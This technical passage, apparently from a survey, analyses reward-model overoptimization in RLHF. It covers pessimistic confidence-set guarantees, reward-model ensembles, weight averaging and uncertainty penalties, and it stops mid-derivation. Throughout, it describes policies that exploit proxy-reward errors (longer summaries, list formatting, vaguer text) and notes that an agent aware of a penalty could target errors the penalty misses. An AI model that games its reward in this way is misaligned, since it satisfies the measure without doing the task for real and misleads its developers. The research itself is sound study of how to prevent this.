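where $J(\pi;r)$ is the policy's average reward under $r$, and $\mu$ is a known baseline distribution of responses. This has the same max–min form as the method of Xie and colleagues, with a baseline subtracted for the reason that led to $v$. The set $\mathcal R$ limits errors in reward differences and leaves single scores undetermined. A lemma in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) likewise limits the error of a general maximum-likelihood reward only on differences between compared responses.

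If the true reward $r^*$ is in $\mathcal R$ and the baseline is one of the available policies, then $\hat\pi$ cannot be worse than the baseline:

$$J(\hat\pi;r^*)-J(\mu;r^*) \;\ge\; \min_{r\in\mathcal R}\big(J(\hat\pi;r)-J(\mu;r)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because the minimum is taken over a set that includes $r^*$. The second holds because the baseline scores zero against itself and $\hat\pi$ has the highest score of any policy. Neither step depends on coverage. Zhan and colleagues recommend setting $\mu$ to the distribution that produced one side of the comparisons, so that $\hat\pi$ is at least as good as those responses on average.

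To guarantee an improvement, one needs coverage. Let $\pi$ be the policy that the result should match. Its coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ is the largest possible ratio, over the reward functions in the class, of the error in $\pi$'s advantage over the baseline to the root-mean-square error on compared pairs. If that ratio is at most 3 and the typical error on compared pairs is 0.1, the error in the advantage is at most 0.3. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

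$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; C_\pi\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, $c$ is a constant and $\kappa$ is the same exponential factor as $1/\gamma$ above. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ grows roughly in proportion to $d$, and the theorem recovers the earlier result up to logarithms.

Whole responses are extremely hard to cover if the reward functions are unrestricted. The coefficient can then be as large as the square root of the highest ratio between a response's probability under $\pi$ and its probability in the data. If $\pi$ is up to twice as likely as the data to choose each token, that ratio can reach $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, over 100 tokens. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough when labellers judge whole sequences, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards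 for the steps. In their hard problems, every method has a loss that does not shrink with more comparisons.

The guarantee can therefore be useful for long texts only if the reward class lets labels on some responses constrain the scores of others. A small class does this well but may not contain the true reward. Enlarging the class makes it more likely to contain the true reward, but more of its members then fit the recorded labels while disagreeing on other responses, so both the coverage coefficient and $\mathcal N$ can grow.

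Labelling individual steps would make a wide reward range less of a problem, since the advantage of one step can have a much smaller range than the total reward. But pessimism is harder to apply to these labels because they reflect an action's value when the best policy is followed afterwards. Zhu and colleagues point out that a confidence set for that value gives no lower bound for other policies. Zhan and colleagues instead prove a result for a greedy policy with such labels. It requires that the best action usually be better than the others by a clear margin, and that one side of the comparisons include every possible action.

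### Six conditions

The two analyses rest on the following conditions. The numbers serve to identify them when judging practical defences.

1. The true reward lies in the model class. If it does not, every candidate can make the same mistake, as when straight lines fitted to short answers all favour longer ones. Taking the minimum then corrects nothing.

2. Labels follow the assumed choice model, with the true reward as the quantity behind the choices. If labellers favour padding, the Bradley–Terry model may describe their choices perfectly, and the confidence set then shrinks around their bias. Other departures distort the fit itself. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback* (2024) gives an example with three options, in which the second always beats the first and the third always beats the second. If the first pair is more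 than about 40 times as common as the second pair, a fit with bounded rewards ranks the second option above the third. Pessimism doesn't help, because it penalizes the less-tested third option more.

3. The confidence set contains the true reward. Conditions 1 and 2 make this possible, but the set must also be large enough, or the chosen policy's lower bound can exceed its true value. The proofs leave the constants in $\rho$ and $\zeta$ unspecified, so a developer has to choose them. They also treat labels as independent, and a thousand labels that share one annotator's quirk contain less evidence than the formula assumes.

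4. The data cover a good comparison policy relative to the baseline. If they don't, the theorem remains true but its bound may never become small. The result can still be no worse than the baseline, as long as the other conditions hold. It may simply fail to improve on it.

5. The minimum applies to a policy's whole value, relative to a baseline. Taking a separate minimum for each prompt still gives a valid lower bound if each is relative to the baseline, but the bound can be far too cautious, as in offline reinforcement learning. Omitting the baseline is more serious. Suppose one candidate reward gives responses E and F scores of 1 and 0, and another gives them 8 and 10. The lowest scores are 1 for E and 0 for F, so E wins. But the second candidate's objection to E has had no influence, only because its scores are higher overall. Relative to F, the worst case for E is −2, and F wins.

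6. The algorithm solves the max–min problem. If the search over policies stops early, its shortfall adds to the loss. Failure to find the least favourable reward does more damage, because some policies then receive scores that are too high, and the search over policies will tend to find them.

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the last problem is computationally hard in general. They propose replacing the strict confidence set with a penalty for fitting the labels badly, then alternating between two updates. The first changes the policy to raise its reward, and the second changes the reward function to lower the policy's advantage over the baseline while still fitting the recorded comparisons. They report no experiments with this version, and their theorem does not cover what alternating updates find when the policy and reward function are both neural networks.

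A more common procedure, described in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026), fits a single Bradley–Terry reward instead of taking the minimum over rewards. It uses this reward to score a fixed dataset, then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on the scored data. That algorithm may be pessimistic about actions missing from the dataset, but it treats the fitted scores as correct.

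Zhu and colleagues write that their algorithm "may not be directly implementable" when the reward is a neural network. They suggest heuristics such as conservative Q-learning, or a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and consider their analysis a rationale for such penalties. The analysis does not prove that any of these heuristics gives a valid lower bound on a policy's value.

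## Ensembles of reward models

Minimizing over every neural-network reward function that fits the comparisons is impractical, but minimizing over five is easy. A developer trains several reward models on the same preferences, scores each response with all of them and combines the scores into one proxy reward. Developers hope the models will agree where the data determine the right score and make different mistakes elsewhere, so that disagreement indicates a possible error.

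### Three rules and an example

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ that $k$ reward models give a response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_{i} R_i, \qquad R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{UWO}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i}\big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2$$

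The second is the worst-case rule, and the third is the variance-penalty rule, in which $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The abbreviations stand for worst-case optimization and uncertainty-weighted optimization. The mean is not pessimistic, because a large enough overestimate by one member raises it even when the others are accurate.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt.

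| | Response 1 | Response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 1.8, 2.1, 1.9, −0.5 | 1.2, 1.1, 1.3, 1.2, 1.2 |
| Mean | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Worst case | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.97 | 1.20 |

The mean selects response 1, and the two pessimistic rules select response 2. The pessimistic rules avoid a bad answer if the fifth model's low score reflects a real fault in response 1, but they discard the better answer if that score is wrong.

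The variance penalty selects response 2 only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.27, so at $\lambda = 0.1$ it selects the same response as the mean. The right $\lambda$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every score in the table halves the means but divides the variances by four, and $\lambda = 0.5$ then selects response 1, by 0.61 to 0.60. A value of $\lambda$ that works for one set of reward models may therefore be too small or too large for another.

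### Why the scores need a common zero

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't determine the constant a reward model adds to all its scores for a prompt, so members of an ensemble may end up with different constants. Suppose the fifth model in the example scores everything for this prompt 3 points higher. Its scores become 2.5 and 4.2, so it still scores response 2 higher by 1.7 points. But the lowest score for response 1 is now 1.8, while the lowest for response 2 is still 1.1, so the worst-case rule switches to response 1. The variance-penalized score also switches to response 1, by 2.03 to 1.08, because the offset makes the members appear to disagree about response 2. The mean still favours the same response, since the offset raises both averages by 0.6.

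Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the minimum and the median are meaningless without a common zero. They add a small term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) + \eta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) + r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)^2\Big]$$

The new term pulls the midpoint of each compared pair's scores towards zero without penalizing the gap between them, which the labels determine. (In the paper, the term has a plus sign in an objective to be maximized, which would instead push the scores away from zero.) With the midpoints near zero, every member scores responses relative to roughly the same reference point, much as the theorems for preference data subtract a baseline. On new prompts, the correction's effect depends on how well it generalizes.

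Coste and colleagues describe no such step. Their ensemble members started from the same pretrained model, which probably keeps the offsets similar, but some of the disagreement they penalized may have come from differences in the zero point.

### What the ensembles achieved

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design, with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, each with 44 million parameters in most experiments. The five shared their data and hyperparameters and differed only in random seed, which determined the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers ran one arm with clean labels and another with 25% of the labels made wrong, to approximate how often human annotators disagree.

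The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, about 8.4 nats from the starting policy. Compared with a single reward model, all three rules improved the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. (The abstract gives the largest gain as 70%.) With noisy labels, the gold score eventually declined under the mean but not under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty.

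The single-model baseline is an average over the five ensemble members, which behaved very differently. With clean labels, the member with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, while others with lower losses did. A developer with only one reward model could therefore have been lucky or unlucky, and could not have used validation loss to find out which. Part of the benefit of an ensemble is that it reduces the risk of depending on a single unlucky seed.

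Most of the benefit in best-of-n seems to come from averaging. With noisy labels and 12,500 samples, responses chosen by the ensemble's mean beat those chosen by a single model 57.8% of the time, compared with 58.3% for the worst-case rule and 58.2% for the variance penalty. This fits the theorem of Monteiro Paes and colleagues that averaging reduces independent errors, even without pessimism.

Pessimism made more difference under PPO. The following table gives win rates against single reward models with noisy labels, for the smallest and largest proxies.

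| Proxy size and method | Mean | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million, best-of-n | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million, PPO | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion, best-of-n | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion, PPO | 56.2% | 63.1% |

The PPO figures vary by three or four points depending on which single model is used for comparison, so the gaps of 7 and 8 points are suggestive but not large.

Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization over 3,000 PPO steps but did not stop it. Adding a KL weight of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered its final score considerably. The ensemble therefore still needed a KL penalty, but one twenty times weaker. When the researchers extended training to 10,000 steps with the weak penalty and noisy labels, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable.

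Coste and colleagues also tracked the variance among the members during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized the mean, but only to about 1.2 times under a variance penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$. The growth without the penalty supports the idea that optimization moves towards responses on which the members disagree. The smaller growth with the penalty is weaker evidence, because the training objective rewarded low variance, and a policy can achieve that by finding responses that all five members overrate. The better gold scores suggest that this mostly did not happen.

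Four members did about as well as five and noticeably better than three. Most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked, and the gains persisted with larger proxies and more data.

### A less favourable comparison of the rules

Eisenstein and colleagues found smaller differences between the rules. They trained reward models from T5, a family of language models, on human comparisons of summaries and of chat responses, and they tested two kinds of ensemble. The members of a *finetune ensemble* all start from the same pretrained model, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues, while the five members of a *pretrain ensemble* each start from a different model, pretrained from scratch with its own seed.

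For best-of-n summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the average single model had a win rate of 85.3% over the unoptimized policy. A finetune ensemble that used the mean reached 87.3%, and a pretrain ensemble reached 90%. Choosing a pretrain ensemble over a finetune ensemble mattered more than the rule for combining scores. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean did slightly better than the mean alone only for summaries scored by the smaller reward models, where variance may be the bigger problem.

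Policies trained with reinforcement learning against some of these ensembles still overoptimized. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles reduce the problem without eliminating it, partly because all the members can make the same error. The two studies' results may differ because of their labels. Coste and colleagues created much of the error in their noisy-label experiments by corrupting labels at random, and averaging the members' rewards and using their disagreement work best against random errors.

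### Cheaper ensembles

Five reward models take five times the memory and computation of one, both to train and to score each response. One way to reduce the total is to share most of the network among them. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W$ and trains only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 66,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. An ensemble can then consist of one frozen model and several small corrections.

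Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the members of an ordinary LoRA ensemble are too alike. As PPO moved the policy away from its starting point, their disagreement grew quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50. Beyond that, their disagreement was hardly any use for distinguishing good responses from those of an overoptimized policy, which appeared at a KL of roughly 50 to 100.

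To make the members differ, Zhai and colleagues stack their $A$ matrices into one tall matrix and add a training term that favours a high ratio of its nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values) to its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). For two members whose $A$ matrices are single rows of length 1, the ratio is 1 if the rows are identical and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Dividing by the Frobenius norm ensures that scaling up the matrices does not raise the ratio. With this term, disagreement rose gradually throughout optimization.

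The method's penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation of the ensemble members' scores. Rescaling the scores changes the standard deviation by the same factor, so it does not affect the ranking, as it could if the penalty used the variance. The number of parameters trained across the whole ensemble was equal to 4.53% of the parameters in the smaller reward model and 1.25% of those in a 7-billion-parameter one.

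On summaries, a policy trained on the ensemble's mean score still overoptimized badly, and subtracting the standard deviation eliminated the decline. The penalized policy earned a lower proxy score but a higher gold score. Because both policies used the same kind of ensemble, this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty better than one between an ensemble and a single model. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may also discourage good responses that look unusual. They report gains on question answering too, but the gold model there had 3 billion parameters and the proxy 7 billion, so the case for treating the gold model as the better judge rests on its larger training set.

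In this method, the preference loss applies to the average of the members' scores, so the labels constrain only the average. One member could rank a recorded pair wrongly if the others compensated. The diversity term then pushes the members apart without reference to the data. Their disagreement may be a useful warning, but it is not the spread of a confidence set, in which each reward function explains the comparisons.

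An ensemble can use even less compute by sharing one network among several linear output layers. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on another way of merging reward models, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking than these linear ensembles.

### Averaging weights instead of scores

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, remove the extra cost of scoring altogether. They train $M$ reward models from the same pretrained network, with different data orders, learning rates and starting checkpoints, and then average their parameters:

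$$\bar\phi = \frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

The single network with parameters $\bar\phi$ supplies the proxy reward, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with an ordinary reward model. Averaging the parameters of neural networks usually produces a useless model, but it works here because shared pretraining keeps the fine-tuned models close together, in a region where models between two good ones are also good.

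A first-order expansion shows what the averaged model computes. Write $R(\phi)$ for the score that a response gets from a model with parameters $\phi$. Then

$$R(\phi_i) \approx R(\bar\phi) + \nabla R(\bar\phi)^\top(\phi_i - \bar\phi)$$

The deviations $\phi_i - \bar\phi$ add up to zero, so averaging both sides over the members gives

$$\frac1M\sum_{i} R(\phi_i) \approx R(\bar\phi)$$

Weight averaging is therefore approximately the mean rule. The members' disagreement lies entirely in the gradient term, which cancels. For the two responses in the example, the averaged model would output roughly 1.46 and 1.20, which would not show that one member had scored the first response at −0.5. No later step can therefore subtract a penalty for disagreement. The method makes the estimate more robust but provides no lower bound.

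Beyond this approximation, weight averaging is even less pessimistic than averaging predictions. In a simplified two-layer model, Ramé and colleagues show that a feature which a training run learns with probability $p$ has weight $p$ in the average of the predictions but $p^2$ in the weight-averaged model. For a feature that only one run in five learns, these weights are 0.2 and 0.04. The smaller weight helps if the rare feature is a memorized labelling error, and in experiments with 25% corrupted labels the weight-averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels. But if only one member has learned to detect a real fault, weight averaging also reduces the effect of that detection on the score, whereas the worst-case rule would use that member's score.

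Ramé and colleagues tested weight averaging on summarization. A policy trained against the average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The judge was the same language model that had labelled the training comparisons, so the win rate reflects that model's preferences, including any flaws in them. Scores from a separate control reward model still rose and then collapsed, though averaging more models delayed the collapse. Averaging ten models delayed it longer than averaging six but did not raise the peak. To limit cost, the researchers tested ordinary score averaging with only two models, and weight averaging did better, including when it also used two.

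They list losing the disagreement signal as a limitation of their method, but they cite Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that plain averaging often does about as well as rules that use that signal.

### One formula for the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the three rules from a single expression. Imagine an adversary who wants a response to score badly and can choose how much weight $q_i$ to put on each of the $K$ members' scores. The adversary pays a price for departing from equal weights, equal to $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the chosen weights from equal ones. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total that the adversary can achieve:

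$$\tilde r = \min_{q}\;\left\{\sum_{i} q_i R_i + \beta \sum_{i} q_i \log (K q_i)\right\}, \qquad \sum_i q_i = 1$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_i$ equal to a constant (the multiplier for the constraint) gives $R_i + \beta\log(Kq_i) + \beta = \text{constant}$, and so

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-R_i/\beta}}{K\,C}, \qquad C = \frac1K\sum_{j} e^{-R_j/\beta}$$

Low scores get exponentially more weight. Substituting $\log(Kq_i) = -R_i/\beta - \log C$ back into the total makes the rewards cancel, which leaves

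$$\tilde r = -\beta\log C = -\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-R/\beta}\big]$$

where the expectation is over the members with equal weights. The same formula holds for any distribution over the reward for which the expectation is finite.

At $\beta = 1$, the adversary puts 74% of the weight for response 1 on the fifth member instead of 20%. The result is 0.81, compared with 1.20 for response 2, so the formula agrees with the pessimistic rules. Changing $\beta$ recovers each of the three:

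- When $\beta$ is very large, departing from equal weights costs too much, and $\tilde r$ approaches the mean.
- When $\beta$ is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score. In general, $\tilde r$ lies between the minimum and the minimum plus $\beta\log K$, so it approaches the worst-case rule.
- In between, expanding the exponential and the logarithm gives

$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta} + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\beta^2} - \cdots$$

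where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance and $\kappa_3$ is the third central moment, which is negative when the low scores are the outliers. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For a normal distribution the remaining terms are zero, so the variance penalty is then exact.

Truncating the formula after the variance term can make the penalty unreasonably large. The full formula never gives a value below the minimum score, because no weighted average of the five scores can be lower, but the truncated version can. At $\beta = 0.1$, response 1 gets −0.34 from the full formula and −3.39 from the variance penalty, although no member scored it below −0.5. A normal distribution fitted to the scores has a tail that extends below all of them, and a large $\lambda$ gives that tail a lot of influence.

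Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ for the adversary and for the KL penalty on the policy, which would remove the need to tune $\lambda$, though they note that the two can differ. The KL weight of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues would imply $\lambda = 50$, a hundred times the 0.5 used for the variance-penalty win rates above. With $\lambda = 50$, the variance penalty would give Response 2, on which the members nearly agree, a score of 1.0, below its minimum of 1.1. The full formula at $\beta = 0.01$ stays within 0.02 of the minimum, so at realistic KL weights using the same $\beta$ amounts to the worst-case rule. Hahami and colleagues report no experiments testing their suggestion.

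The variance is also hard to estimate. For normally distributed scores, the relative standard error of a variance estimated from $K$ members is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is about 71% for five members and falls to 10% only with 201. With five members, the estimate is less than a quarter of the true variance about 9% of the time, and a policy that searches many responses will tend to find the ones whose penalty is too small. Even the choice of denominator matters at this size. For response 1, Coste and colleagues divide by $K$ and get a variance of 0.97, while Hahami and colleagues divide by $K-1$ and get 1.21. They still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because the later terms in the expansion are even harder to estimate.

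The derivation clarifies what each rule assumes, but it doesn't justify pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with the signs reversed, $+\beta\log\mathbb{E}[e^{R/\beta}]$, from a Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty. It gives response 1 a score of 1.75, above its mean. The formula doesn't determine which sign to use, but someone who expects the reward model's errors to be exploited has a reason to prefer the pessimistic one.

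### Checking the rules against the theorems

Condition 5 of the guarantee for preference data requires the minimum to apply to a policy's whole value, relative to a baseline. All three rules work one response at a time, so the worst case can come from one member on the first prompt and another on the second, even if no single member gives both answers a low score. If the members' scores vary independently around their mean with standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest of five is on average $1.16\sigma$ below that mean. A policy's average worst-case score is lower by the same amount, however many prompts it covers. Averaging each member's scores over 100 prompts before taking the minimum would reduce the gap to about $0.12\sigma$. The difference affects the ranking of policies when the members disagree more about some policies than others.

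The theorem's version would be easy to compute for an ensemble of only five reward models. A developer could average each model's scores over a batch of responses, subtract that model's average score for baseline responses to the same prompts, and train against whichever model gives the lowest result. The subtraction would also correct for the models' scores not sharing a common zero.

Condition 3, that the confidence set must contain the true reward, is harder to satisfy. Five functions will almost never include the true one, but the worst-case score is still a valid lower bound for a response if at least one member does not overrate it. Suppose each member is equally likely to overrate or underrate any response, independently of the others. All five then overrate a given response with probability 1/32, or about 390 of 12,500 candidates. Most of these errors may be small, but best-of-n favours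 the largest. By a union bound, 18 independent members would be enough for the lower bound to hold for all 12,500 responses at once with 95% confidence.

However, members that share a dataset are not independent. Coste and colleagues trained all five on every comparison, because models trained on less data performed worse. The members' disagreement therefore reflects how much the fit depends on the random seed, while the radius $\rho$ in the theorem reflects how much the fit could have changed with different labels. These can be very different. In the four-response example from Zhu and colleagues, the fit has a single optimum, so five seeds would produce five identical reward models. When the one comparison of B with C came out wrong, all five would overrate A and B by 2.4 points. Their variance would be zero, so every rule in this section would make the same choice as the greedy policy.

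Neural reward models trained from different seeds disagree, but no theorem relates the size of their disagreement to the size of the error.

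## Whether uncertainty estimates detect reward errors

Suppose five reward models score a response at 1.9, 1.95, 2.0, 2.05 and 2.1, and its true reward is 0. The variance of the scores is 0.005, so the variance-penalty rule with $\lambda = 0.5$ subtracts only 0.0025 from a mean score that is 2 points too high. The worst-case rule gives 1.9, which is still 1.9 points too high. The guarantees for pessimism require a penalty at least as large as the error, which here is 800 times the variance penalty.

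A larger $\lambda$ does not help much. If the penalty is a multiple of the standard deviation, the multiple would have to be 28 to cover the error here, where the standard deviation is 0.07. A good response whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 would then lose about 8.5 points. Disagreement is useful only if it is large where the errors are large and small elsewhere.

### How closely disagreement follows error

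Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, used summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, to test whether uncertainty estimates detect reward errors. They built an ensemble from copies of one pretrained language model. They gave each copy a new output layer with random starting weights, then fine-tuned the whole network on its own random half of the human comparisons.

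The ensemble's combined predictions were well calibrated. When it gave a 70% chance that labellers would prefer one summary, they preferred it about 70% of the time. But a 70% prediction can mean either that labellers split 70 to 30 on that pair or that the ensemble had too little relevant training data to predict their preference well. Only the second kind of uncertainty, called epistemic uncertainty, shrinks with more data. A pessimistic penalty has to measure this kind, and disagreement between ensemble members is meant to do so.

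One test selected up to 4,096 comparisons for training by how much the ensemble's members disagreed about them. This did not raise the ensemble's accuracy faster than selecting pairs at random, though it should have if disagreement marked gaps in what the ensemble had learned. In earlier work on Atari games and simulated robots, a similar method had helped in about three quarters of the tasks.

All the pairs may have been equally informative, which would explain that failure without any fault in the uncertainty estimates. So Gleave and Irving ran a second test in which they knew the right answers. They trained a model on all the human comparisons, treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, and drew labels from them to train a new ensemble. They then measured the ensemble's error on each pair as the KL divergence between its prediction and the known probabilities.

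The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three ensemble members and reached its maximum of 0.36 only with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variance. If disagreement and error were jointly normal, then given two pairs of summaries, the pair with more disagreement would have the larger error about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A signal this weak might still help on average, but it is far from giving a bound on the error.

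Training the members on different halves of the data made no significant difference. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, and they guess that thousands of members might be enough. They tested only one task. The test was also lenient in that the "true" probabilities came from a model of the labellers' choices, so any bias in those choices counted as correct.

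### Different pretraining, same mistakes

If shared pretraining is the problem, disagreement between reward models should detect errors better when the models start from separately pretrained networks. Eisenstein and colleagues could test this because they had fine-tuned each of their five pretrained T5 models with five seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out data. For example, the 3-billion-parameter summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

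The reward models were less interchangeable once one of them had selected the responses. The table shows each judge's average score for the summary that a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked from 64 candidates.

| Judge | One random summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that picked it | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Models with the same pretraining | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Models with different pretraining | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

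Reward models with the same pretraining as the selecting model measure 89% of the gain that it measures, and models with different pretraining measure 76%. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses about half of the discrepancy that an ensemble with varied pretraining reveals. The table does not show that the remaining 76% is a real improvement.

Reinforcement learning widened these differences, especially under a weak KL penalty, where the extra variety of pretrain ensembles helped. With 770-million-parameter reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL weight for summaries from 0.03 to 0.01 and scored the resulting policies with a larger reward model. The score fell from 1.66 to 1.56 for a finetune ensemble but rose from 1.85 to 2.04 for a pretrain ensemble, with both ensembles averaging their members' rewards. With 220-million-parameter reward models,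 the score fell for both.

Subtracting the standard deviation added almost nothing to these results. At the weaker KL penalty, the middle-sized pretrain ensembles scored 2.04 with the mean alone and 2.02 with the subtraction, and the smallest scored −0.82 and −0.96. So varied pretraining made the average more accurate, but the members' disagreement was not much use for detecting reward errors.

The larger reward model that served as judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those comparisons, they found more reward hacking after reinforcement learning. A judge trained on the same labels as the reward models tends to miss the errors it shares with them.

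Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for such common errors by hand and found five:

- A chat policy trained to be helpful began to answer in lists. The share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied longer passages. The longest stretch of text shared with the original post also doubled.
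- A policy trained to write factually consistent summaries of news articles made them shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, so they became vaguer and offered fewer claims that could be wrong.

The changes appeared in policies trained against individual ensemble members and in those trained against the pretrain ensemble's mean, although for lists only three of the five members led to rates near 50%. The ensembles therefore did not protect against these changes.

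These errors have different origins. Labellers slightly preferred longer summaries, and optimization greatly amplified that preference. But labellers showed no obvious preference for lists, which were equally common in preferred and rejected answers, at about 8%. The reward models must have picked up that association indirectly, perhaps from features that tend to accompany lists. Such an error would be hard to find by inspecting the preference data.

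Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can move into a region where every reward model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

### Which Goodhart effects a penalty can catch

A penalty on ensemble disagreement works best against regressional error, provided the noise differs between members. A mislabelled comparison that every member learns from can raise all their scores together.

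Whether an ensemble detects extremal error depends on how its members extrapolate. In the earlier example, the quality of an answer is $10x - x^2$, where $x$ is its length in hundreds of words, and labellers have scored only answers under a hundred words. If each member draws a straight line through any two of those answers, every member predicts a quality between 81 and 100 for a 1,000-word answer, whose actual quality is zero. The members disagree by up to 19 points, but all of them overestimate the quality by at least 81. If the members were flexible curves instead, some might bend down beyond the data and others up, and the worst-case rule would then avoid the long answer.

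Causal error is even harder to detect, because the misleading feature, such as length, is usually in the training data, so every ensemble member can learn it. A padded answer may also look ordinary, so a measure of unfamiliarity may not flag it.

Adversarial error can take any of these forms, and an agent that knows how the penalty works could aim for errors that the penalty misses.

Biased labels make the proxy reward wrong before any optimization. As the ensemble members train on more of these labels, they disagree less and the penalty shrinks, but the error stays the same size.

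### A confidence region from one reward model

Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that measure how far a response is from the preference data. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, developed one that needs only a single reward model. The model's last layer multiplies a vector of features $e(x,y)$ by a vector of weights $\phi$ to get the score. Zhang and colleagues treat the features as fixed and put a confidence region around the weights, which brings neural reward models close to the linear theory of Zhu and colleagues. The uncertainty of a score is

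$$U(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_{i}\sum_{y\in\{y_w^i,\,y_l^i\}} e(x_i,y)\,e(x_i,y)^\top$$

where the sum includes both responses in every comparison and $b$ is the radius of the region. A response gets a small $U$ if its features resemble combinations that were common in the data. After the developer has computed $M^{-1}$ once, each new response costs one matrix multiplication.

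Their theorem assumes an infinitely wide network and bounds the error by $U$ plus a constant. Zhang and colleagues drop the constant because it does not affect comparisons between responses, but $U$ alone is not an upper bound on the error. If the margin of error is $U + c$, the usual argument limits the loss to $2U + 2c$, where $U$ is the value for the best response, and the $2c$ stays the same as $U$ shrinks.

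A more serious difference from the linear theory is that Zhu and colleagues build their matrix from the *differences* between compared responses, whereas $M$ sums over individual responses. In their four-response example, labellers compare two bad responses, A and B, many times, compare B with C once, and never see D, the best response. With 500 comparisons and a negligible $\lambda$, the widths before multiplying by the radius are as follows.

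| Response | True reward | Width from differences | Width from individual responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| B | −1.0 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.063 |

The individual-response matrix assigns low uncertainty to A and B because they appear often, even though a single noisy label determines whether they are better than C. When that label is wrong, the fitted rewards are about 1.5 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.1 for D. No choice of $b$ then ranks D above A or B, because D has both the lowest score and the largest penalty. The proof borrows a step from bandit problems, in which each observation concerns one option, but that step does not carry over to comparisons in this example. The two matrices may well agree more closely on real data, where compared responses differ in many features, but the experiments do not test this.

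### The adversarial policy step

Zhang and colleagues use the confidence region in a method they call adversarial policy optimization, or AdvPO. It maximizes the policy's value under the least favourable weights in the region, relative to a set of reference responses. Let $g$ be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of the reference responses. The adversary solves

$$\min_\phi\; \phi^\top g \quad \text{subject to} \quad (\phi - \hat\phi)^\top M (\phi - \hat\phi) \le b^2$$

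With a multiplier $\mu/2$ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives $g + \mu M(\phi - \hat\phi) = 0$. The constraint holds with equality at the minimum, so $\mu = \sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}\,/\,b$ and the least favourable weights are

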